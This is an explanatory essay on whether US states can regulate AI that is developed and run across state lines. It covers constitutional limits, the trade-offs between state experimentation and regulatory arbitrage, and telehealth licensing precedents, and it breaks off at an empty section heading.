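# Can State Regulators Oversee AI Deployed Across State Lines?

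## What power does a state have over AI built and run elsewhere?

In the United States, most of the law on how companies and professionals may use artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the states, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. But a handful of companies build the leading models, sell them in every state, and run them in data centres that may be far from both their offices and their customers. States already oversee doctors who treat patients by video, nurses who work in several states and insurers that sell policies nationwide. Regulating AI is a new use of the same legal powers.

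State legislators are using those powers often. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026, compared with 159 in 46 states in all of 2025. The 2026 count excludes 28 laws on data centres and any enacted after June, so the final total will be higher. The law firm Goodwin, in *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), put the number of AI bills under consideration in 2026 above 1,500, and the startup advocacy group Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), found them in 45 states. These counts give only a rough idea of the burden on companies, since a one-paragraph disclosure rule and a long safety statute each count once.

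### Who does the regulating

A state's authority over AI rests on its police power, the general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Unlike Congress, which may legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution, a state needs no specific grant of power, so it can license doctors and inspect restaurants without federal permission. Rubenstein concludes in *Federalism & Algorithms* that most state AI rules fit easily within the police power.

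State bodies differ in how much power they have over AI. A professional licensing board, such as a state medical board, decides who may practise an occupation in the state and can suspend or revoke a licence. It has strong power over licence holders but little over anyone else. Insurance departments license insurers, review their policies and prices, and examine their finances, so they deal with AI when an insurer uses a model to set a premium or refuse a claim. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, has the widest reach, because consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive business practices in almost any trade and with any technology. But attorneys general mostly sue after harm has occurred and do not approve products in advance.

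State AI offices and committees are new, and most of them only advise. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched all fifty states for such committees and found them in 31, 18 of which had published a report. Legislatures and governors set up these groups largely because policymakers lack technical expertise. The groups study AI and recommend laws that other bodies then enforce. Utah's office is an exception because it can agree to relax state rules for a company testing a product.

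### One chatbot, three states

Suppose a company in California builds a health chatbot and runs it on servers in Virginia. A patient in Ohio asks it whether to stop taking a blood-pressure drug, gets bad advice and ends up in the hospital.

Ohio has the strongest claim, because the customer and the injury are both there. It can act without waiting for an AI statute. Its legislature was still considering five AI-related bills in January 2026, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). If the company advertised the chatbot as a substitute for a doctor, Ohio's attorney general can treat that as deception of an Ohio consumer, wherever the company has its offices. Similarly, state AI laws generally apply to any firm that serves the state's residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*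 (2026).

If the patient reached the chatbot through an Ohio clinic, the state medical board can discipline the clinic's doctors, who hold Ohio licences, for relying on a bad tool. It cannot discipline the California company in the same way, because the company has no Ohio licence. The board could try to argue that the company was practising medicine without a licence, but legislatures wrote the laws against unlicensed practice with human beings in mind.

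California law reaches the company as a builder of AI, but it gives the Ohio patient limited help. The state's companion-chatbot law, which covers services that simulate a continuing relationship, requires a published protocol for users who show signs of suicidal thinking, but it applies to operators that offer the service to users in California. California's training-data law is more useful to people in other states because it makes developers of generative AI post a description of their training data online, where a patient in Ohio can read it as easily as one in Fresno. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, asked a federal district court to block that law. The court refused, and the dispute has gone to the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

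Virginia has the weakest connection to the case. It can regulate the data centre as a building that draws power and water, and most of the data-centre laws Brennen describes concern electricity bills, water, tax breaks and permits. But the company could move the work to servers in Oregon overnight without the patient noticing, so a rule about medical advice that depended on server location would be easy to escape.

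The answer in this example depends on which of two principles is used. A host-state rule applies the law of the state where the patient, customer or user is, here Ohio. A home-state rule applies the law of the state that licenses the provider or where the provider is based, here California. Medical licensing and consumer protection mostly follow the host-state rule. Company law is closer to the home-state rule, since Delaware's rules govern the internal affairs of a corporation chartered there even when it does business in Ohio.

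A home-state rule invites regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges its business to fall under the most lenient regulator available. The chatbot company could move to a state with few AI rules and serve Ohio under those rules. A host-state rule prevents this but subjects companies to different rules in each state they serve. Industry groups often complain about this. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association, lists differing definitions, obligations and enforcement standards among the burdens.

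A host-state rule can also leave a gap, meaning a harm or actor that no regulator has both the power and the means to address. Ohio's attorney general has power over the chatbot company but may have no staff who can test a medical model. California, where the company is based, may have better-equipped officials but no legal basis for acting on behalf of someone in Ohio. The patient then has no effective regulator, even though neither state has been careless.

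### How a model differs from a travelling nurse

State licensing developed to regulate people. A nurse who moves from California to Ohio is in one place at a time, treats a limited number of patients, and has a record that a licensing board can look up. Her competence next month will be about the same as it was when she passed her examination.

One AI model can serve patients in every state at the same time, so a dangerous flaw in it is present in every state, while each state's officials see only the complaints from their own residents. The company can also update the model at any time, so the version an Ohio official tested in March may have been replaced everywhere by April.

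That uniformity is partly a business decision. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI services that make fake nude images of real people, by a combined vote of 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect. On September 4 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues, and state officials can now fine companies that break it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026) reports that Grok already worked differently in Minnesota by then. So a company can fit a service to one state's law, though switching off an image feature is much easier than giving one state a model that reasons differently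 about blood-pressure drugs.

Responsibility for an AI system can also be split between two parties, which does not happen with a nurse. The developer is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is the company or professional that uses it on or for other people. They are the same firm when a patient uses the chatbot company's own app, but not when an Ohio clinic buys the chatbot. State laws on training data and on marking AI-generated images apply to developers, while laws on automated decisions about jobs, loans or medical care place much of the burden on deployers. The clinic knows the patient but cannot see inside the model or repair it. Only the developer can do that, and it may never learn what the clinic used the model for. A licensing board that can discipline only the clinic therefore has no power over the company that can repair the model.

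### How far the Constitution lets a state reach

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have read into that grant a limit on the states themselves, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has not acted. Its core is a ban on protectionism. In Rubenstein's example, a state law that put duties only on AI developers from other states would almost certainly fail, while one that put the same duties on all developers would pass this test.

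Cases are harder when a law treats everyone alike but imposes most of its costs outside the state. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Because the state imports nearly all its pork, farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Two farm organisations sued, conceding that the law did not discriminate but arguing that a state may almost never enforce a law whose practical effect is to control commerce beyond its borders.

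All nine Justices rejected that argument, as NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) points out. Nearly every state law has effects in other states, and a rule against such effects would have endangered many ordinary statutes. The ruling left states considerable power over AI. The Ohio attorney general's case against a California company does not fail merely because the company might have to change a product it sells nationwide.

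The Justices split on the farmers' other argument, which relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against farmers' money. Gorsuch and Thomas, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden. The other four Justices would have let the claim go ahead. Six Justices therefore accepted that courts can do this weighing, and five, including Barrett, thought the alleged burden substantial. Only four held both views, so California won.

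*Pike* therefore survives, but a company that relies on it must show more than high compliance costs. The pork producers had alleged extra costs of over $13 a pig, or 9.2 per cent, according to Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memorandum the law firm wrote for an AI industry group. That was not enough, because farmers could meet California's standard for all their pigs, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there.

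Whether an AI company has the same choice depends largely on engineering. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on online material in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, reasoning that internet publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reasoning no longer holds, since companies now locate their users and switch features on and off by state. It relies on a 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding Texas's age checks for pornography sites. That was a free-speech case, so applying it to commerce is the essay's own inference, but what happened to Grok in Minnesota is consistent with the essay's argument.

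The argument weakens for a model that anyone can download, because a developer who publishes a model openly has no practical way to keep it out of Ohio. Arnold & Porter think a company has a better *Pike* claim if a state regulates every tool used there, including tools the developer never offered to its residents. They are less sure about free, open-source products, because a court might regard giving a product away as one way of doing business, and the Constitution does not protect a particular way of doing business.

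*Ross* also left open how far a state may regulate conduct that happens entirely elsewhere. Arnold & Porter give the example of a North Dakota law that regulates how companies develop AI rather than how people use it in the state. If the development has little effect in North Dakota, the law is vulnerable, perhaps under constitutional principles other than the Commerce Clause. This matters in practice because California, New York and Illinois now regulate the developers of the most powerful models directly, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and many of those developers are in California. New York and Illinois would presumably answer that a catastrophe caused by such a model would also do harm outside California. No court has settled how likely or how large the local harm must be for such a law to stand.

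Price controls are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota blocked a state law on drug prices that the challengers said governed sales wholly outside Minnesota, and a federal appeals court ruled against the law in 2025. Exemptions can also expose a law to challenge. The trade publication Feed Strategy reports that a judge has let part of a new challenge to the California pork law proceed because the pork company Triumph made specific allegations that an exception for slaughterhouses tilts the market. An AI law with an exemption that happened to benefit local firms could face the same kind of claim.

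Federal law can override all of this state authority, which is called preemption. Congress can say in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts will also set aside a state law if a company could not obey both it and a federal law, or if it would defeat the federal law's purpose. A federal agency can displace state law by issuing a binding rule if Congress gave it the authority. Voluntary guidance cannot displace state law, and executive orders generally cannot either. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws does not invalidate any of them by itself. The order directs federal agencies to pursue lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on funding. Federal inaction also does not count as a decision to leave AI unregulated. Rubenstein writes that state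 law cannot be preempted where Congress has passed nothing.

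## When do separate state rules produce knowledge, and when do they produce arbitrage?

The usual argument for leaving a subject to the states is that they can try different rules and learn from one another's results. Its best-known statement is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a licence to make or sell ice, and a newcomer could not get one unless the existing supply was inadequate, according to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law. The majority sided with him, holding that making ice was a private business and that a legislature could not limit the number of firms in it to control competition. Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". His dissent reflected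 his support for more active government as well as for federalism, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*.

Brandeis wanted judges to leave Oklahoma alone, so he didn't need to explain why a state would bother to experiment. He could also assume that the effects would stay in Oklahoma, because ice is heavy and melts. A plant sold mostly to people nearby, and if licensing raised the price, Oklahomans paid it. The economists Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, argue that an experiment that poses no risk to other states may also bring them no benefit.

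### Who pays for the experiment

Suppose ten states share a problem, and a trial of a new rule would show how to deal with it. The trial costs the host state 4, counting staff, evaluation and the political damage if it fails. The knowledge is worth 1 to each state, including the host. A state that runs the trial alone therefore loses 3, so no state runs it, even though the ten states together would gain 10 from a trial that costs 4.

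If all ten shared the cost, each would pay 0.4 for something worth 1. But each would do better still if the other nine paid and it copied the result for free. Economists call this free-riding, and it can also happen under a voluntary agreement to share costs.

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, was the first to analyze this problem formally for a federal system. In her model, state politicians want to be reelected. A governor whose new policy fails has to face the voters, while a governor who waits can copy whatever worked elsewhere. She concluded that this free-riding weakens politicians' incentive to experiment, so states try too few new policies.

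Free-riding probably reduces the number of evaluations more than the number of laws, so it is compatible with states having passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026. Passing a law is fairly easy for a legislature. Finding out whether the law worked is hard, because somebody has to collect data before and after, find a comparison group and publish results that may embarrass the sponsor. Most of the benefit of that work goes to other states, which gives each state a reason to leave it to the others.

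The theory also predicts that big states will experiment more, because they keep more of the benefit. In the example, a state that received 5 of the 10 would run the trial by itself. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, looked for this pattern in 602 state policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020. They counted a state as an innovator if it adopted a policy in the first year that any state did. California ranked first, but Texas and Florida were in the middle and much smaller Connecticut was near the top. Neither population nor income predicted innovation. This is only a rough test of the theory, because a state can be first to pass a law without running a trial that others can learn from.

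### Why the trials may be hard to learn from

Callander and Harstad also ask whether states that experiment choose experiments that are useful to one another. In their model, two states prefer different points on a line, which could run from a simple disclosure rule to strict advance approval. Each state picks a policy to try and then decides whether to pay for a trial. Once the results are in, each keeps its own policy or copies its neighbour's. A state loses more by copying the further the copied policy is from the one it prefers.

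One of their numerical examples shows how a neighbour's trial can discourage a state from running its own. A trial costs 0.25 and has a one-in-three chance of success, and a success is worth 1. A state with no neighbours expects to gain 0.33 from a trial, which exceeds the cost, so it runs one. If an identical neighbour is also running a trial, the state can copy a success at no cost, so its own trial matters only when the neighbour fails. The expected gain falls to one third of two thirds, or 0.22, which is less than 0.25, so the state waits.

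Differences between the states reduce this temptation, because a neighbour's success is worth less to a state that wanted something else. With these numbers, two states whose preferences are 0.5 apart will each try the version they like best. When their preferences are only 0.4 apart, each can keep the other experimenting only by trying a version the other would not want to copy, so the two trials end up about 0.63 apart. For the two states together, the best trials would be about 0.22 apart, with each state choosing a version closer to its neighbour's preference so that a success would be easy to adopt. Both would be better off if they agreed to try their own favourite versions, but neither can trust the other to keep experimenting. If their preferences are closer than 0.24, only one state runs a trial.

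The states with the most to learn from each other have the strongest reason to choose rules that are hard to compare. Callander and Harstad find that the problem grows with the number of states. If nine states each run a trial with a one-in-three chance of success, the chance that all nine fail is under 3 per cent, so a tenth trial would rarely matter.

Callander and Harstad find that making policies easier to copy can leave both states worse off, because it makes waiting more attractive. It works better for a state that copies a success to pay the state that produced it, and a large enough payment gives both states the right incentives. In the ten-state example, the host would break even if each of the other nine paid it a third of a unit for a result worth 1. A national government that later imposes one state's policy on everybody can also encourage experiments, since each state wants its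 own version to win. But they find that this stops being an advantage when there are many states, because another state is then almost certain to succeed.

Callander and Harstad test none of this on data, and legislators seem unlikely to draft a chatbot bill to discourage other states from copying it. But a weaker version of their point doesn't require that motive. States have little reason to design their rules so that other states can learn from them.

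Their model also mostly leaves out the value of variety. Strumpf (2002) argues in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* that a local government can learn more by trying something new than by repeating a neighbour's experiment, so free-riding can produce a wide range of trials. That range is useful when nobody knows which of many approaches is promising. It is much less useful for testing whether one particular rule reduces harm, because that takes several states with the same rule and several without it.

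### Do states copy what works?

Even a good policy experiment does little for other states if they ignore the result. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) examines how states changed their Children's Health Insurance Programs between 1998 and 2001. Under these programmes, states insure children from poorer families with federal help. The study compares pairs of states year by year and records whether one state moved its programme closer to the other's. The comparison covers features such as eligibility limits, benefits, waiting periods and the fees families paid (Gilardi and Füglister, 2008, *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*).

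States were more likely to move towards a successful state's policy than towards a failing one's. Success mattered more when a change cut costs and when a legislature, rather than an agency, made it. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours. Gilardi and Füglister point out a weakness in the measure. It records that two programmes became more alike, which can happen without either state having looked at the other.

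*When the smoke clears*, an article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, similarly found that states were more likely to copy youth smoking laws from states that had managed to limit smoking among young people. States were also better at copying successes if they had a more professional legislature or if their own towns had already tried such restrictions. Expertise at home therefore seems to help a state learn from others, so states that lack AI staff may struggle to make up for it by following the leaders.

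Both policies had an obvious measure of success, and the federal government also paid much of the bill for the insurance programme. The wider evidence is less encouraging. DellaVigna and Kim estimated how well a state's adoption of a law can be predicted from earlier adoption by similar states, scoring different kinds of similarity on a common scale. In the 1970s, geographic closeness scored 0.36 and similar voting in presidential elections scored 0.10. By the 2010s, closeness scored 0.42 and voting 0.48. Having the same party in control of the governorship and both legislative chambers scored highest, at 0.64.

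Voters' opinions do not seem to explain the party effect. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views and data on migration between states, the score for party control in the 2000s and 2010s fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that, since 1990, one party taking full control of a state's government has raised the chance of the state adopting a policy that suits that party by about 2 percentage points. Between 1950 and 1989, such a change made no difference.

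Among policies that economists had already evaluated, DellaVigna and Kim found that party now matters for the spread of both effective and ineffective ones. The clearest case is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 per cent after that. Republican-voting states were slower to join even though a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

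These findings do not contradict Volden's, whose data end in 2001, just as the party effect was starting to rise sharply. DellaVigna and Kim stress that most of their results describe patterns and do not establish causes, and that they have no measure of success for most of the policies. But they found that laws now spread faster than they used to. Whatever a state's politics, if it copies a two-year-old law, it has little evidence of whether that law works.

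### When the supplier chooses the rule

The models so far assume a host-state rule. A home-state rule allows regulatory arbitrage, and a small example shows how much harm that can add.

Suppose an AI service is offered in ten states of equal size. Nine states have a strict law, under which the service harms 1 user in every 1,000. The tenth has a lax law, under which it harms 2. Under a host-state rule, nine tenths of users are covered by the strict law and one tenth by the lax one, so the average harm is 1.1 per 1,000. Under a home-state rule, if every company offering the service moves to the lax state, the average is 2. With a million users, 2,000 people are harmed instead of 1,100, even though none of the nine strict states has changed its law.

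The companies do not all have to move for this to happen. Average harm under a home-state rule is 1 plus the share of users whose provider is based in the lax state. With these numbers, average harm is higher under a home-state rule than under a host-state rule once companies in the lax state serve more than a tenth of all users.

The lax state has little reason to tighten its rule. It gains the fees, taxes and jobs that the companies bring, while nine tenths of the users, and so of the harm, are elsewhere. A state also has too little incentive to host a useful trial, because it bears the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit.

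Arbitrage also destroys information. Under the host-state rule, an analyst could compare the lax state with the other nine and see that the strict rule halves the harm. Under the home-state rule, harm is 2 per 1,000 everywhere, so the same comparison would suggest that the states' rules make no difference.

The example includes only harm, however. If the strict rule also kept people from using a useful service, or raised its price without making anybody safer, a move to the lax state could be good. Defenders of regulatory competition make this argument about banking, where they think competition reduces unnecessary rules.

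A host-state rule does not remove all the pressure on states either. Lawmakers may hold back labour and environmental rules for fear that businesses will move away, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024). A factory that leaves takes its jobs and escapes the state's rules. An AI company cannot escape a host-state rule by moving its offices, but it could threaten to withdraw its service from the state.

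### One set of rules, two examiners

Banking allows a direct test of whether a more lenient regulator does damage. This is normally hard to study because banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and those that choose one may differ from those that choose the other. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks under the same rules from 1996 to 2010. Since the mid-1990s, the two kinds of examiner have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. Both use the same scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

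Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some banks seem to have tidied up their books before a federal visit, so the difference in toughness may be larger than the ratings show.

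The leniency appears to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. A bank with a wider gap between its state and federal ratings was also more likely to get into severe trouble later. These correlations are weaker evidence than the ratings comparison because states differ in many other ways.

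Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as the reason for state regulators' leniency, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. State regulators were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about how a crackdown would affect the local economy. They were also more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. A state that regulates a large local AI employer could be lenient for either reason, and this would not be visible in the text of its law.

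Banks' decisions about which states to enter or move to were related to the size of the gap between state and federal ratings. Agarwal and colleagues also cite the mortgage lender Countrywide, which changed regulators in 2007 after its existing ones began to examine its property appraisals more closely.

### Four conditions for a useful experiment

The models and the evidence suggest that separate state rules produce useful knowledge when measures are comparable, results are published, harm stays in the state, and the supplier cannot choose its regulator.

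Measures are comparable when states count the same outcome in the same way. Bank examiners used a common scale, and without it nobody could have shown that one group was more lenient. If Ohio counts complaints about medical chatbots while another state counts cases in which a doctor disagreed with the chatbot, nobody can use those numbers to compare the two states' rules. With AI, the states also need to record which version of a system they tested. Shared measures can show how well a rule achieves a goal, but not which goal to choose. Rubenstein argues that the country is nowhere near agreeing on what AI policy should optimise for, and a trial cannot determine how much delay in access to care a state should accept in exchange for fewer bad answers.

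The results have to be published, including the failures. When a state suspends a rule for a company, as Utah has done for AI prescription renewals, other states learn little if they hear only about the successes. But Callander and Harstad warn that the easier a result is to copy, the less reason a state has to pay for producing it. Publication therefore works best when other states or the federal government share the cost of the trial.

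Brandeis assumed that the harm from a state's experiment would stay in that state. A state that allows a medical chatbot to advise its own residents puts mainly those residents at risk, and its voters can punish the officials who allowed it. If a state relaxes its rules on how developers secure powerful models against theft, a stolen model could do damage anywhere, including to people who cannot vote in that state.

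The last condition, that a supplier cannot choose its regulator, rules out most home-state arrangements. Insurers have used lenient states too, so the problem is not confined to banks. The condition protects the public and also keeps the evidence reliable. Agarwal and colleagues needed a fixed rotation of examiners because banks that pick their own regulator are not a fair sample. If careless AI companies moved to the lenient state and careful ones stayed where they were, the lenient state would have a worse record even if its rule made no difference.

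## What did telehealth show about care delivered across state lines?

Telehealth is medical care by telephone, video or written message. It is the closest precedent for the health chatbot in the Ohio example, because one company can serve patients in every state from wherever its clinicians are. States apply a host-state rule, under which a doctor generally needs a licence recognised by the state where the patient is during the visit, as Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*. If a student from Ohio calls her usual doctor from a dormitory in Michigan, Michigan must allow that doctor to treat her.

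Each state also sets its own rules on how licensed doctors may practise remotely. Some have required an in-person examination before a doctor prescribes anything to a new patient, while others accept a first visit by video. Many do not let doctors prescribe based only on an online questionnaire. States can also restrict which drugs clinicians prescribe remotely. A national company therefore needs clinicians licensed in every state it serves, and may have to run its service differently in different states.

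### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

The best-known fight over such a rule took place in Texas. Teladoc, a Dallas company, sold employers a subscription that let their staff speak to a doctor by phone at any hour. The doctor read the patient's medical history online, called the patient and could prescribe some drugs, but not controlled substances such as opioids and stimulants. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the doctors who treated Texans held Texas licences, though some lived in other states. They therefore met the host-state licensing requirement, but the Texas Medical Board objected to how they practised.

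A Texas rule from 2003 required a doctor to reach a diagnosis before prescribing, using accepted practices "such as" a patient history and a physical examination. In June 2011 the state medical board wrote to Teladoc that the rule required a face-to-face examination. Teladoc sued in state court, and in December 2014 an appeals court ruled that the board had in effect changed the rule by turning a list of examples into a list of requirements. The board then rewrote the rule, issuing an emergency version in January 2015, which a state court blocked, and adopting a permanent one in April. Before prescribing, a doctor would have to examine the patient in person or through a medical site with suitable equipment. A patient's home could count as such a site only if it had diagnostic technology that few homes have.

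Teladoc sued in federal court, arguing that the rule violated antitrust law and the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the rule on antitrust grounds five days before it was due to take effect. Teladoc presented evidence that a consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for a doctor's office visit and $1,957 for an emergency room visit. About half of its patients had no regular doctor.

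The board's only justification was that the rule would improve the quality of care. The board relied mostly on doctors' statements about individual mistakes, such as a Teladoc doctor prescribing ear drops to a patient with a sinus infection. It also cited a study of Teladoc's use by a large public employer in California. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two researchers, told the court that the board had presented hypotheses from the study's introduction as findings. For the three conditions Teladoc treated most, 6 per cent of its calls led to follow-up care, compared with 13 per cent of office visits and 20 per cent of emergency visits.

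These figures do not prove that telephone care is as good as an examination. The board said Teladoc's users in the study were younger and healthier than other patients, and healthier people need fewer second visits. But the board had no data showing that telephone care was worse. The ruling was also narrower than it looks, because the board had chosen not to claim immunity from antitrust law at that stage.

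A Texas rule requiring an in-person examination could have damaged Teladoc's service everywhere. Texas supplied 23 per cent of the company's revenue in 2014, and some of its customers were employers that wanted the same service for staff in many states. Teladoc's president testified that its bankers would not go ahead with a planned sale of shares if the rule took effect. Teladoc argued under the Commerce Clause that the rule discriminated against doctors who lived outside Texas. The board replied that the rule inconvenienced a doctor in San Antonio with a patient in Dallas just as much as a doctor in Oklahoma City. The case ended before any court gave a final ruling.

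Teladoc's antitrust claim depended on *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a Supreme Court decision about a dental board that tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The Court held by 6 to 3 that a board controlled by people who practise the profession it regulates is immune from federal antitrust law only if its restriction carries out a clear state policy and a state supervisor from outside the profession reviews the substance of its decisions and can veto or change them.

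Most of the Texas board's members were practising doctors. The board argued that the state's courts and legislature supervised it, but in December 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas disagreed. Judges could decide only whether a rule was lawful, not whether it was good policy. The legislature had last reviewed the board in 2005, and that review did not let legislators veto individual rules.

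The board appealed, with support from the American Medical Association and the Texas Medical Association, according to The Hospitalist. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, opposed the appeal. By the time the board dropped it in October 2016, the board had agreed to support new legislation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Telehealth Expansion Finally Comes to Texas* (2017). Governor Greg Abbott signed the resulting statute in May 2017. It ended the board's power to require a face-to-face visit, held remote care to the same standard as in-person care and barred regulators from setting a higher one, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017). Teladoc dropped its lawsuit that November, according to Semko's *Teladoc Antitrust Litigation Reaches the End of the Road* (2017).

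Antitrust law did not settle how much telehealth Texas should allow. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) acknowledges that legislatures are generally free to put other goals ahead of competition, so elected lawmakers could have passed the in-person rule themselves. The lawsuit made the doctors on the board defend the restriction with evidence, but they had little.

### What happened when states waived their licensing rules

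In spring 2020 the states ran a much larger, unplanned trial. MMIT's *How Will Interstate Telehealth Licensure Waivers' Expiration Impact Medicare Beneficiaries?* reports that all fifty states and Washington, D.C., allowed out-of-state clinicians to treat their residents remotely so that patients could get care from home during the pandemic. Penn LDI's *A Big Boost for Patients That Largely Went Away* explains that some states offered emergency licences and others accepted a valid licence from elsewhere. Some also dropped the requirement that the clinician and patient already know each other. Several waivers lapsed in mid-2021, and most of the others ended with the states' public health emergencies.

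States introduced the waivers just as the pandemic was pushing patients online anyway, so the waivers' initial effect is hard to isolate. What happened when they ended is better evidence, because states let them lapse at different times.

The fullest data on who used the waivers come from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits* (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) examined all claims in the traditional part of the programme. In the first half of 2021, 8.4 million patients had a telemedicine visit, and 422,547 of them, or 5 per cent, had at least one with a clinician in another state. People living within 15 miles of a state border made up a third of the patients but had 57 per cent of the out-of-state visits. In Washington, D.C., 38.5 per cent of telemedicine visits were out of state, and over nine in ten of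 those were with clinicians in Maryland or Virginia.

In about 63 per cent of the out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the same clinician in person. The typical user was someone whose usual doctor worked across a state line. A smaller group needed care that was hard to find locally. Cancer patients had the highest rate, at 9.8 per cent of their telemedicine visits, and people with out-of-state visits were more likely than others to live in rural areas.

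The study relied mainly on home addresses, which miss patients who are travelling. *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address* instead used the location of the patient's internet connection. It found that nearly one in five visits were out of state, in a setting where licensing limits did not apply. The address on file gave the wrong state in 12 per cent of visits. Clinicians are supposed to check where a patient is at the time of the visit, but regulators rarely enforce this.

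*Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers* (Koumpias, Fleming and Lin, 2024) covers about 2 million people with private insurance around Chicago, Davenport and St. Louis, three urban areas that cross state lines. All had received mental health care in 2019 and later caught COVID-19. After states waived their licensing rules, out-of-state telehealth rose by 0.84 percentage points as a share of all mental health visits, a 1,680 per cent increase from a starting share of about 0.05 per cent. The study has no comparison group, because all the states in it had waived the rule.

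Koumpias and colleagues could better isolate the effect of the second kind of waiver because Illinois waived only its licensing rule, while Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Wisconsin also let clinicians take on patients they had never met. The extra waiver had no measurable effect on visits by new patients, the group it was meant to help. It mainly moved existing patients' out-of-state care online.

Bressman and colleagues compared Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin, where waivers lapsed in mid-2021, with five states that kept theirs for at least another year. Using claims from the insurer Elevance Health, they followed 45,087 patients in 55,845 pairings with an out-of-state clinician. In the states where the waiver had lapsed, the odds of a pair having any visit over the next year were 24 per cent lower, and 35 per cent lower when patient and clinician lived more than 200 miles apart. The odds did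 not drop where the clinician already held a licence in the patient's state, a situation the licensure compacts try to make more common.

Some of that drop may reflect other differences between the states. In-person visits fell by more than remote ones, which is odd if a rule about remote care caused the drop, and patients in the three states already tended to live farther from their clinicians. Bressman and colleagues conclude that patients stopped seeing the doctor instead of switching to in-person visits. They also found that many patients and their clinicians continued remote visits after the waiver lapsed, and suggest that clinicians often did not know the law had changed. Mehrotra, whose evidence had helped Teladoc, is a co-author, and the paper calls for licensing reform.

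These studies show that the waivers helped some people keep their doctors. None measured whether patients' health got better or worse, so they don't show whether care across state lines is riskier than care within one state. They provide no evidence that letting the waivers lapse protected anyone, or that keeping them was free of risk.

### Stimulants by subscription

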